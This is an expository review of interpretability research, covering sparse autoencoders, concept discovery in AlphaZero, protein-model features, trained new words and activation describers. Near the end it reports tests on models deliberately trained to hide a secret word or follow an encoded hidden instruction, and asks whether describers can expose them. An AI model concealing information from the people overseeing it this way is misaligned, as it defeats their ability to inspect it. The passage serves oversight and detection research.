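1. Convert every text into a vector with a language model, and train an SAE on these vectors.
2. Select the features that best predict the outcome.
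3. Have a language model describe them. Each description becomes a hypothesis, such as that headlines about protests get more engagement.

The features included how-to questions, tax cuts for the wealthy, criticism of Congress for doing nothing, and people named Katie or Kathryn. The method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than skipping the SAE, asking a language model for hypotheses, or counting words and topics, and raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

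Peng and colleagues also point to work that used close relatives of SAEs to study how a language model computes its answers. In one example, the model had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were already active before it began the second line, so the model had planned the rhyme. Changing the features confirmed this. When the model added 36 and 59, one feature stood for sums of roughly 40 and 50 and another for a result ending in 5. Hardly anyone would have compiled a probing dataset for the first of these.

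Similar searches have found features that distinguish two versions of a model, features that predict protein stability, and features of chatbot answers that human raters prefer. In one set of ratings, people often preferred toxic answers and disliked those that stressed environmental sustainability. An auditor could have tested for either preference, but only after suspecting it.

An unreliable SAE feature can still help researchers form a hypothesis. If a feature leads them to suspect that protests attract readers, they can label which headlines mention a protest and compare the engagement figures directly, without using the SAE. Even if the feature missed half of the protests, the new labels will cover them. Researchers using SAEs this way still need labelled data, but the features help them decide what to label.

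The distinction between the two kinds of task is convincing, and it explains why a method can be poor at detection but good at suggesting ideas. The evidence that it is good at suggesting ideas is weaker than the evidence that it is poor at detection, since the main experiment comes from the group that makes the argument. That experiment also concerns texts rather than networks. A feature that predicts clicks is useful even if no language model uses it, but an explanation of a network has to identify something the network uses, as the couplet experiment did.

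### A rival method without training

Balasubramanian and Feizi challenge SAEs even as a tool for discovering concepts. They regard an SAE as a lossy database because training compresses a collection of texts and activations into a list of features, losing some of the information. Their alternative, HARP, keeps the whole collection. It stores 26 million activations from about 3,900 documents, each with its surrounding text, and gives a language model tools to search them for the concepts in a new vector of activations.

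1. Retrieve the stored activations most similar to the vector and read the texts they came from.
2. Guess what the texts have in common, for example that they are about music.
3. Average the matching activations to get a concept vector, and remove that direction from the original vector.
4. Search again with what is left, to find the next concept.

The test used 200 summaries of bills in the US Congress and 200 short Wikipedia passages. For each text, the methods received only the average of its activations and had to name five main concepts. Another language model judged coverage, here the share of the text's main concepts that appeared in the answer. HARP's coverage was 1.6 to 1.9 times that of the trained methods, an SAE and a language model trained to describe activations.

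HARP did badly on the bills at first because its database held few legal texts and nothing that resembled the bills. Adding a small set of legal documents solved the problem, whereas an SAE with the same gap would need new training. Being easier to extend is a practical advantage for HARP, but the comparison was uneven because HARP got extra legal documents while the SAE remained as Google had published it. Movva and colleagues had trained a separate SAE for each of the same two collections.

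This measure of coverage is also narrower than explaining a network requires. It counts the topics of a text, which a search for similar texts is best at finding. It does not count a feature like the planned "rabbit", which is not a topic of the line the model has just written. HARP does show that, for naming topics, a public SAE adds little to what a language model can learn from reading similar texts.

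### Common and rare concepts

The legal texts raise the general question of how far an SAE's features depend on what it was trained on. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, give a partly reassuring answer. They assume that a network builds its activations from a fixed set of basic features and uses only a few of them for any one text. Under some further conditions, they prove that an SAE finds the most common of these first. Let pᵢ be the share of texts in which basic feature i is present, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares for all features beyond the m most common. An SAE with room for m features is then certain to find feature i if

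pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

where C is a constant that does not depend on the size of the SAE. Suppose that C is 2 and that six features are present in 50, 30, 10, 5, 3 and 2 percent of texts. With room for three features, T is 5 + 3 + 2 = 10 percent, so the guarantee applies to features present in at least 20 percent of texts, which are the first two. With room for five, T is 2 percent and the guarantee extends to the first four. The guarantee is cautious, and in simulations SAEs found many more.

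To test the theory, they trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features on two large models that turn texts into vectors. About 70 percent of the directions in an SAE with 4,096 features had a close match in every larger SAE. When they trained SAEs of equal size on different collections of text, 26 to 59 percent of the directions matched. For principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, the figure was mostly 0 and never above 15 percent.

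So discovery does not depend only on the quirks of one dataset, though 41 to 74 percent of the features had no counterpart when the text changed. The 70 percent also concerns the common end of the range and amounts to about 2,900 directions, or 2 percent of the largest SAE.

SAEs can become much less accurate as the number of directions they have to recover grows. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested them on artificial activations generated from known directions, so the results could be checked. Each example had 768 numbers and combined about 60 directions. With 3,072 directions in total, all equally common, a popular type of SAE recovered them almost perfectly, with an average cosine similarity of 0.98. The similarity fell to 0.81 with 6,144 directions and 0.23 with 9,216. Making some directions much rarer than others, as concepts are in real text, lowered it further.

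Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) tend to miss rare concepts, which are also the most expensive to label, so they help least with the concepts that labelled datasets cover worst. In a skin-disease model, an SAE might well find a feature for redness but would probably miss mite tracks, which hardly appear in SkinCon.

### Different features from the same data

Two SAEs trained on the same text with the same settings can learn different features because training starts from random values. According to Barez and colleagues, the two often share fewer than half of their features, and rare features vary most. This fits the theory of Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, in which only common features are stable. This variation is a problem for any claim about a network that is based on one particular feature.

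Choi and colleagues blame part of the problem on the encoder, which has to calculate all the feature values in a single step. When they kept an SAE's directions fixed and searched for the best values for each example instead, the correlation with the true values rose from 0.83 to 0.98 in one of the artificial tests. Their method, ConSDL, makes this search part of training and adds a penalty when two active features have similar directions.

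On two small language models and two image networks, ConSDL's directions had an average similarity of 0.84 between training runs, compared with an average of about 0.71 across six kinds of SAE. ConSDL beat the best of the six by only 2 percent on this measure, and by 13 percent on the consistency of feature values. It also found finer distinctions, such as separate features for bottle necks, bubbles and beer in glasses where one SAE had a general feature for beer bottles. Choi and colleagues have not shown that the method works on models with billions of parameters, and it takes more computing time.

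A method could make the same mistake in every run, so agreement between runs does not prove that the features are real. In the artificial tests, the more consistent methods also recovered more of the true directions. But the activations in those tests were built as sums of separate directions, and nobody knows how closely a real network's activations match that structure.

The penalty on active features causes another kind of error, called absorption. Barez and colleagues give the example of a feature for words that start with S. It may stay inactive on the word "short" because a special feature for "short" already encodes the first letter, so the SAE needs one fewer active feature. Someone who relied on the feature's description would conclude that the network had not detected the first letter. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept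 Hierarchies?*, found that absorption also systematically damages the relation between general and specific concepts in SAEs for images. Larger SAEs may help, since Peng, Kleinberg and Garg found general features that disappeared as the SAE grew and returned when it grew further.

### Convincing features that explain little

A feature with a clear description may reveal nothing about what the network has learned. Kantamneni and colleagues cite work by Heap and others, who found that SAEs trained on language models with random weights also produce interpretable features. As in the untrained network for handwritten digits, random layers preserve enough of the input that texts about baseball can end up close together even though the network has learned nothing about baseball. A random network is therefore a useful control, and a feature that appears only in the trained network is better evidence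 of learning.

For image networks, Kumar and Ahuja measured how much of the output the discovered concepts can account for. They looked at the last layer, where a network's score for each class is a weighted sum of its activations, and asked whether a weighted sum of the concepts gives the same scores:

score for class i = (importance of concept 1 × its strength in the image) + (importance of concept 2 × its strength) + …

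They turned the scores into probabilities and measured the error as half the sum of the absolute differences between these and the network's own probabilities. If the network gives three classes 0.9, 0.1 and 0, and the concepts give 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the error is (0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1) ÷ 2 = 0.2. The error ranges from 0, a perfect match, to 1, the worst possible.

The table shows four of the seven methods compared, for a network that recognises about a hundred kinds of object. Each method found five concepts per class. ICE is a predecessor of CRAFT, and HU-MCD represents each concept by several directions instead of one.

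| Method | Error in the probabilities | Same top class as the network |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.20 | 99.2% |
| HU-MCD | 0.38 | 99.7% |
| ICE | 0.63 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | 0.88 | 90.6% |

Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful to the network, even those whose concepts look convincing. Earlier tests gave better results because they measured whether the concepts lead to the right class, as the last column does. ICE's concepts nearly always do, but they get the probabilities badly wrong. One reason for such errors is that most of the methods look for a class's concepts only in images of that class, so the concepts for "dog" produce meaningless scores on a picture of a chair.

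Their standard is strict because a short list of concepts must reproduce the probabilities of every class, while many users only want to know why the network chose the top one. It also covers only the last layer. The SAE did best on this test, but when a network had to predict attributes of faces, the SAE's concepts gave the right answer 82 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for MCD, the method HU-MCD builds on.

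Finally, people learn what an SAE has found through a description, which can be wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989. A language model had described it as "names of researchers and scientific authors", presumably because the texts it saw contained Italian surnames. A labelled dataset of places exposed the mistake.

Without such a dataset, the only way to catch a wrong description is to check how well it predicts the feature's values on other texts. But if the feature represents a pattern that has no name, a language model can describe it only with a vague phrase or the name of something similar, and the description will get a low score. A description of a feature that stands for nothing in particular would also get a low score.

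## Chess and protein models and the checking of unlabelled concepts

Researchers need a way to tell an unnamed concept from a meaningless pattern without relying on a description. Chess provides one, because a good idea helps a player win whether or not anyone has named it. The best-studied chess network is part of DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned only by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human player. The network takes a position and estimates who will win and which moves are promising. A search procedure then uses these estimates to explore continuations.

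### Labels from a chess program

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) began with concepts that players already have. They treated a concept as any function that turns a position into a number. Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program, contains functions for concepts including king safety, mobility and threats. McGrath and colleagues wrote 116 more, including one that returns 1 if the player to move still has both bishops and 0 otherwise. They could then label up to 100,000 positions from human games for each concept with almost no effort. But the list was limited to concepts that somebody had already programmed.

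For a graded concept such as mobility, the probe predicts a numerical value and is scored by r², the share of the variation in that value that it explains. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0. The researchers trained a separate probe for each concept at every layer and at many stages of AlphaZero's training. As controls, they also trained probes on the raw board and on the untrained network, where many of the concepts were hard to decode.

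Many concepts became decodable quite suddenly, after about 32,000 of the million training steps. In the longer preprint by McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), probes for Stockfish's overall score reach an r² above 0.75 from about layer 10 onwards. Probes could also detect whether the opponent threatened checkmate in one move, more accurately in later layers. This suggests that the network looks at least one move ahead even without the search.

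To see which concepts were related to the network's estimate of the result, the researchers also tried to predict that estimate from six of Stockfish's functions. Material (the value of the pieces on the board) and space began to improve the prediction after 2,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility began to improve it only after 8,000 steps and became important from 32,000. The former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, a co-author, reached a similar order before he had seen these results. He studied games between versions of AlphaZero and judged that the version at 32,000 steps beat the one at 16,000 because it evaluated material better. He thought the main advance by 64,000 steps was in king safety. His agreement is stronger evidence than another probe result would be, because he judged the play rather than the activations.

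Some of the probes failed, many of them on concepts about pawns, such as the number of pawns on the same colour squares as a bishop. The probes themselves may be the cause, because a penalty kept most of their weights at zero, and information about pawns is spread over many squares.

In at least one case, a probe's apparent errors reflected something real about the chess positions that the label left out. McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where the probe for Stockfish's overall score was furthest off. In all 12 where the probe was too favourable to White, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's scoring function can leave this out because another part of the program plays out exchanges first.

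Much of the network remained unexplained. For many concepts, accuracy stopped rising around layer 10 of 20, so the list of concepts explains little of what the later layers add. McGrath and colleagues also used a method without labels to split each layer's activations into 36 recurring patterns, 720 in all. They could interpret some of these, including one that counts how many of the opponent's pieces can move to each square, but not most of the ones in later layers.

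### Concepts from better and worse lines

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched AlphaZero's later layers for concepts that people do not have. They used AlphaZero's preferences between lines of play in place of labels. Their 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, gives the details.

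1. Let AlphaZero play itself, and keep the positions in which the finished version and a slightly weaker, earlier version prefer different moves. From 1,308 games, this left 3,974 positions. The best move in them probably depends on something that AlphaZero learned late.
2. Run the search on a position. Record the activations along the line it prefers, z⁺, and along clearly worse lines, z⁻, some of which branch off only after a few moves.
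3. Find the vector v with the smallest sum of absolute values that scores the preferred line at least as high as the worse ones after every move t:

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ

The inequality is reversed if the plan prevents something, such as the loss of a piece. A vector of zeros would satisfy the condition as written, so the calculation presumably also requires a minimum gap. Suppose this gap is 1 and a layer has only two numbers. After one move, the preferred line exceeds the worse one by 2 on the first number and by 3 on the second. After the next move, the differences are 2 and −1. The smallest vector that meets both conditions is (0.5, 0), which uses only the number that is higher on the preferred line both times.

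Schut and colleagues first tried the method on labelled concepts. The vectors from layer 19 satisfied the condition on 99 percent of held-out examples for the presence of a piece and 92 percent for strategic themes from a collection of puzzles, but only 76 percent for Stockfish's functions. Steering with the vector for a theme could also make the network solve more puzzles on that theme.

However, the layer has 16,384 numbers, and the lines from one position supply at most a few dozen comparisons, so a great many vectors fit. Many of them will fit only because of chance features of that position.

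To remove accidental candidates, Schut and colleagues tested whether each concept could be taught to another network. They searched for other positions in which the concept's vector favours AlphaZero's preferred line, and used these as examples. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on the best move in fewer than 20 percent of these positions. They trained it on some of the examples and measured how often it then chose AlphaZero's move in the rest. Because training on any of a stronger player's moves might help, they trained another copy of the student on random positions from AlphaZero's games as a control. In the published examples, students learned much more from the concept's positions than from random ones. The teaching test removed 97.6 percent of the candidates.

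The remaining concepts also had to be new to people. Schut and colleagues ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games through the network. At layer 19, the activations spanned 8,269 independent directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human ones. They kept a concept only if they could rebuild its vector more accurately from AlphaZero's directions than from the same number of human ones. This removed 27.1 percent of the concepts that had passed the teaching test. At these rates, of 1,000 candidates, 24 would pass the teaching test and 17 or 18 of those would also count as new.

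The novelty test is the weaker of the two. The network learned from AlphaZero's games, so its activations may vary more on those games than on human games even when AlphaZero's games contain no new ideas. An idea can also be rare in human games even though strong players know it. Schut and colleagues concede that novelty is partly subjective, and that a truly new concept may need a new word.

### Teaching four grandmasters

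The student network was an earlier version of its teacher, so its success does not show that people could learn the same concepts. Schut and colleagues therefore repeated the test with four of the world's best players: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave.

Each player worked on three or four concepts. They had two hours to attempt four puzzles per concept, an hour to study AlphaZero's lines for those puzzles, and two hours to attempt about four new puzzles per concept. The puzzles came with no hints about the concepts and were randomly assigned to the first or second set. An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, unless the player's written comments showed faulty reasoning. The study does not report which player got which score.

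| Player | Correct before | Correct after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

The last column follows from the counts. The journal gives the fourth player's gain as 6 points, which would fit 7 of 16.

Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, but this mixture of gains and losses implies at least 0.3. Chance alone would still rarely produce a gain this large, but the evidence is much weaker than the published standard error suggests.

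One of the concepts shows how hard they are to put into words. In one puzzle, the grandmaster put a bishop on a natural square. AlphaZero first uses the bishop to provoke a pawn move near the black king, then retreats it there. The weakness left by the pawn later allows White to give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better. In another puzzle for the same concept, a quiet queen move prepares a pawn advance that may expose White's own king. The player who studied these puzzles had solved none of four before, and solved two of four new ones afterwards. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses to reach strategic and preventive goals. This description would fit many good chess moves, and they admit that it may not capture the concept fully.

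The study had no control group of players who practised on random positions from AlphaZero's games, although the researchers made this comparison for the student network. The grandmasters may therefore have learned only to look for surprising moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it less likely with top players, who look for such moves anyway. Still, a player who goes from none of twelve to five of twelve may have noticed what kind of move the researchers wanted. The results are better evidence that grandmasters can learn something from AlphaZero's lines than that they learned these particular concepts. The study had only four participants, and Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept.

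Matching AlphaZero's move is also not quite the same as playing well. In one drawn position, AlphaZero forced the draw at once. The grandmaster objected that other moves carried no risk and gave a human opponent the chance to go wrong. AlphaZero learned against an equally strong opponent, and its concepts may suit that opponent. The researchers checked its assessment of each puzzle by having it play the position out against itself. This compares the answers with game results, but it would not expose a mistake that both sides make.

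### Protein features and gaps in a database

Biology has no final score as chess does, but concepts can be checked against measurements. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model learns by predicting some of them from the others. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on a small version of the protein language model ESM-2, turning 320 numbers from each of its six layers into about 10,000 features. They compared these features with 433 kinds of annotation from Swiss-Prot, a database that records binding sites, structural regions and other properties of proteins.

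Many features are narrower than the annotations, which complicates the comparison. One is active at just two positions in a type of region that is hundreds of amino acids long. It is never active in the wrong place, but it covers only 1.1 percent of the amino acids it should. Its F1 score would be

2 × 1 × 0.011 ÷ (1 + 0.011) = 0.02

Simon and Zou instead count a region as found if the feature is active anywhere in it. The feature is active in every such region in the test set, so its F1 rises to 1.

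By this measure, up to 2,548 features per layer scored above 0.5 for some annotation, and together they covered up to 143 kinds of annotation. The network's original units had at most 46 matches, covering at most 15 kinds. A network with shuffled weights had no matching features, although hundreds of its features responded to single types of amino acid, which are already visible in the input. The matches therefore reflect something ESM-2 learned.

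A match can still give a feature the wrong name because, as with Broden, the feature gets the closest name on the list. Three features matched the annotation for a barrel-shaped structure found in one family of receptors. One was specific to that family, with an F1 score of 0.998. The other two, with F1 scores of 0.793 and 0.611, responded to barrel structures in general.

More than 80 percent of the features matched no annotation. They may represent biology that Swiss-Prot does not record, or nothing in particular. As is usual with sparse autoencoders, Simon and Zou had a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, describe the features. They checked its descriptions of 1,200 features against the measured activations. They gave Claude example proteins along with Swiss-Prot's information about them, so even these descriptions relied partly on what people had already recorded.

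Simon and Zou report that features can also fill in annotations missing from the database. Suppose a feature is active in 50 proteins, and the database records a certain binding site in 45 of them. The other five count as false positives against the database, but they may have a site that the curators did not record. The feature only has to suggest which proteins to check. The database cannot settle whether they have the site, because it may be incomplete, but other evidence can, such as a separate database, the protein's three-dimensional structure, or an experiment that alters the suspected site and measures whether the protein still binds.

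Such suggestions can be unreliable, as a test of a similar feature in the DNA model Evo 2 shows. The model's developers had found a feature associated with prophages, which are viral DNA inserted into bacterial genomes. *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for detecting prophages, tests this feature on many genomes. The feature marked the prophages cleanly in some genomes and produced mostly noise in others. It averaged 0.636 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is guessing, compared with 0.680 for a classifier built on the same model. That is respectable for a feature learned without labels, but anyone who had seen only the genomes where it worked well would have overrated it.

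Measurements also have to be independent of the network's training. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* applies the method of Simon and Zou to a model further trained on the melting temperatures of nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments. The sparse autoencoder never received the temperatures, but the paper warns that its features are not independent of them. If a feature tracks melting temperature, the model may have learned it from those measurements rather than from the protein sequences alone.

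### Concepts without a game result or a measurement

In these studies, three kinds of evidence took the place of a human label. Each can mislead in its own way.

| Evidence | Example | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | A description predicts where a protein feature is active | The description may fit something that merely accompanies the concept |
| Teaching | Example positions help a student choose AlphaZero's moves | The student may pick up a general style, or the teacher's mistakes |
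| Outside evidence | An experiment confirms a binding site that the database lacks | The network may have been trained on the same measurements |

Teaching worked well in chess partly because game results had already shaped AlphaZero's concepts. Training tends to remove ideas that lose games. Without such results, a concept can be easy to teach and still be wrong. In Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, some probes detected the opinion of the invented expert Alice instead of the tone of a review. Another network could probably have learned Alice's opinion from examples too, and would have passed a teaching test without learning anything about the reviews.

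Suppose a language model rates research proposals, and one unnamed pattern in its activations is strong whenever the rating is high. A causal test could show that the model uses this pattern. Teaching the pattern to a second model could show that the ratings follow a rule another model can learn. Neither test would show whether the pattern tracks good research or fashionable phrases. Researchers could fund some of the proposals and wait for the results, but that would take years, and people would still disagree about which results were good.

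Schut and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by trying their method on known concepts first. Researchers can do the same in any field with some labelled concepts, but success there does not guarantee success on unknown ones, just as probes trained on short lists of cities did poorly on longer lists. How far they can check the unknown concepts depends on how soon they learn whether the model's predictions were right. They can test the concepts behind a forecast of next month's prices within weeks, but would have to wait decades to test those behind a forecast of a policy's effects over fifty years.

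## New words and trained describers for unnamed concepts

The four grandmasters had to study AlphaZero's concepts through example positions, because nobody had words for them. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that researchers should create such words. Their premise is that networks and people categorize the world differently, so some of a network's concepts have no human counterpart. They point to move 37 in the second game of the 2016 match between DeepMind's AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo's move surprised top players, and people still don't understand the general idea behind it.

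A familiar name can also mislead. In 2017 OpenAI found a unit whose activation tracked whether a text was positive or negative and called it a "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would have given it a new name, as a reminder that what the unit tracks probably differs from what people mean by sentiment.

They consider the reply that ordinary language is enough, since a long description can replace a missing word. They agree that it often can, but compare this to talking about buildings without the word "house". The comparison is a good argument that new words are convenient. It is a weaker argument that they improve understanding because, as the paper acknowledges, a word lets people refer to a concept but doesn't explain it.

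### Training a new word

A language model first turns each word into a list of numbers, called its embedding. The method adds one new embedding.

1. Add a word to the model's vocabulary, with a copy of an existing word's embedding as its starting point.
2. Write requests that contain the new word. Pair each with one response that shows the concept and one that does not.
3. Adjust the new embedding until the model is more likely to give the first kind of response and less likely to give the second. Leave everything else in the model fixed.

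The new word resembles a concept vector, except that users can put it in a sentence. If they leave it out, the model behaves exactly as before.

Hewitt and colleagues tried this on a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters. They used a new word about length to replace "ensure" in requests such as "Ensure that the response is between 600-1000 words". The training examples came from 700 instructions, with responses of the right length written by a larger Google model. On new instructions, the original model never met the length requirement, while the model given the new word met it much more often.

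A second word stood for diversity. In the test, the model had to guess a number from 1 to 9. Random guessing finds the right number within ten attempts with a probability of

1 − (8/9)¹⁰ = 69 percent

Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so its chance of guessing the right number was only about 20 percent even after 100 attempts. The new word made its guesses much more varied.

### Asking the model what the word means

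People already had the concepts of length and diversity, so in these experiments people taught the model something, rather than learning something from it. In the follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma-3-4B to explain the new words it had learned for seven concepts, including flattery and wrong answers. The model had never seen definitions of these words.

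To check an explanation, the researchers put it into the request in place of the new word and measured how far the responses changed.

share of the gap closed = (usual score − new score) ÷ (usual score − score of the training examples)

In an informal first experiment, the new word stood for single-sentence answers. Gemma's answers normally averaged 42.9 sentences, and the training examples averaged 1.2. One synonym Gemma generated for the new word was "lack". Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average to 15.8 sentences, 65 percent of the way to the training average. "Lack" also shortened the median answer of a different model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. The paper calls such words machine-only synonyms because people see no connection between them and brevity.

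The table gives the share of the gap closed in the main experiments. A larger model wrote the descriptions by summarising Gemma's answers to twelve questions about each word.

| Concept | New word | Written description | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
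| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 39% |

A description can score highly without being correct. The description for wrong answers includes instructions to reply with random words or characters, break off sentences and make spelling mistakes, but not to give an incorrect answer. It probably scores 127 percent because gibberish also counts as wrong.

The synonyms may also reveal more about where the embedding started than about what it learned, although some of them do change the model's answers. For short answers, Gemma gave "exact", "precise", "accurate" and "identical", and the embedding had started as a copy of "accurate". For the frequent use of "like", it gave "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single", and the starting word was "single".

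### Who chooses the examples

One objection is that people chose the concept and the examples for all these words, as they do for a probing dataset. Both papers contain a partial answer, in which a model sorts the examples.

In the first paper, Gemma wrote seven responses to each of 50 instructions and rated them from 1 to 5. The researchers trained the new word to capture the difference between its highest- and lowest-rated responses. Gemma then gave an average rating of 3.8 to responses requested as "extremely" good in this new sense, and 3.2 to those requested as "extremely not" good. One of the latter was a refusal to provide a tiramisu recipe. The researchers learned something about Gemma's standards from this example, since Gemma often gave refusals its lowest ratings.

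In the follow-up, one new word stood for responses that Gemini rates as more probable than a reference response. Few people could sort examples by that property. Gemma produced such responses 67 percent of the time when the prompt contained the new word, and 28 percent when it contained five examples instead.

In both cases, people still decided which property the model should sort by. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim also suggest training words on pairs of behaviours that people do not yet understand, such as the moves on which two versions of AlphaZero disagree. Such a word could stand for an unnamed concept, but researchers would have to find out what it means, and the model's own explanation might be as misleading as the one for wrong answers.

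### Questions about activations

Another approach is to train a language model to describe activations in ordinary language. This model receives the activations themselves, whereas the model that describes sparse autoencoder features reads example texts. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced the task in 2024 under the name LatentQA. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reproduces one of the LatentQA training examples, which works as follows.

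1. Start with a conversation that has a known property. Here the user has told the assistant to construct a logical paradox involving quantum mechanics.
2. Run the conversation through the target model, the one to be explained, and record its activations.
3. Write a question whose answer follows from the instruction: "In what ways does the assistant engage the user through its responses?" The answer is that it presents paradoxes about quantum mechanics.
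4. Give the describer the activations and the question, but not the conversation, and train it to produce the answer.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended this to a wider range of tasks. A question to their describer might read "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?", where each question mark holds the place of one recorded activation vector v. The describer has its own activations h at that place, and the method adds v after scaling it to the same length:

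h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖

If h is (3, 4), its length is 5. A recorded vector (0, 2) becomes (0, 5), and h′ is (3, 9).

The training set contained about a million examples. About 400,000 were LatentQA questions or yes-or-no questions, such as whether a statement is true, from seven existing labelled datasets. In the rest, the describer had to predict the words just before or after the recorded activations. These examples need no labels because the text supplies the answer.

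The hardest tests used models that other researchers had trained to hide information. In one test, each of 20 models gave hints about a secret word without saying it. The describer named the word in 21 percent of cases, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method that examines the model's internals. In another, the target model followed a hidden instruction given in encoded form, and the describer identified the instruction in 59 percent of cases, compared with 52 percent. The describer was not trained on activations from any of these models. However, it is often wrong, and it gives an answer even when it has little evidence.

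Predictive Concept Decoders, by Huang and colleagues (2025), pass the activations through a layer in which only a few learned concepts can be active at once. The describer receives only those active concepts, which makes its answers easier to trace to their source, but someone still has to interpret the concepts.

### Reading the activations or guessing from the text

A describer can give the right answer without detecting the concept. If it can reconstruct the input text from the activations, it can work out the answer from that text, as any language model could. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested this with questions such as which currency a country uses. A Llama model trained on LatentQA answered 64 percent correctly from activations, the same share as an ordinary copy that received only the text and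 the question.

They then trained another model to reconstruct the text from the activations, and had the ordinary copy answer using the reconstructed text. The average was again 64 percent, so a describer could succeed by reconstructing the text. The result doesn't show that a describer actually does this.

To separate the two explanations, Li and colleagues taught the target model facts about invented people and gave it prompts that did not contain the answers. In the first version, the facts matched the names, so a person with a name common in one country came from that country. In the second, they shuffled the facts, and in the third, they invented the countries, foods and sports as well. The table gives the describer's accuracy.

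| Facts taught to the target model | Country | Favourite food | Favourite sport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suited to the names | 72% | 19% | 29% |
| Shuffled | 3% | 3% | 8% |
| Invented | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The describer did well only where the answer could be guessed from the name. In a reversed experiment, where the describer was trained on the invented facts and the target model was not, the describer gave the "right" answers in 12 to 45 percent of cases. Some of these were probably correct by chance, since each question had at most ten possible answers, but even a chance match on an invented food had to come from the describer's own training.

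Karvonen and colleagues repeated the test with shuffled facts and their broader training data. Accuracy rose from about 5 percent for untrained models to 14 percent for three open models, and a describer for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35 percent. They note that the activations may not contain the facts in an accessible form, since linear probes had reached only 25 percent on a related dataset. Their secret-word results are also hard to explain as guesswork, because the word was not in the text and the describer started from a copy of the model that had never learned it.

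Another test keeps the text the same and changes the problem the model is solving. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, gave a model pairs of maths problems, one complete and one missing a necessary measurement. They found 54 neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", that appeared in the model's reasoning about both versions. They then gave the describer the activations for each phrase and asked it whether information was missing. Its answer was the same for both versions in 53 of 54 cases.

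This result is evidence against the describer only if the target model's activations encoded the gap. Researchers could test this by training a probe on the same activations with labelled data.

Jakkli and colleagues also changed a model's earlier reasoning so that the model reconsidered its answer for a different reason. Whenever the describer correctly updated its explanation, it was repeating a keyword from just before the activations it received. The describer did better when they steered a model slightly towards talking like a pirate. It detected the change even though the text was nearly the same and a language model reading the text did not detect it. Artificial steering of this kind may be easier to detect than an ordinary concept.

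Some of the poor scores may come from how researchers measure success. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) found in *Building Better Activation Oracles* that describers often answer "No" to every yes-or-no question. A describer with this bias can have low accuracy but a high AUC, like a probe with a shifted cut-off. On one test for flattery, the original describer had an accuracy of 0.50 and an AUC of 0.83. The bias explains less of the earlier criticism than Bauer and colleagues suggest, because Jakkli and colleagues had already reported an AUC for flattery, of only 0.60.

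As the most direct control, Bauer and colleagues also trained a model on the same questions but gave it the text instead of the activations. It did about as well as the describer. They ran this control only once, early on, and do not regard the result as strong evidence.

### Descriptions checked by reconstruction

All these describers learn from questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic removed that requirement with natural language autoencoders. One copy of the target model turns an activation vector into a text, and another turns the text back into a vector. Training reduces the reconstruction error, as in a sparse autoencoder, but the vector is encoded as a written description instead of a list of features.

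This goal doesn't require readable text, so the researchers first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude, and then penalised the describer for drifting too far from ordinary language. The finished versions accounted for 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the activations. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French reduced this only slightly, so the wording probably didn't contain a hidden code.

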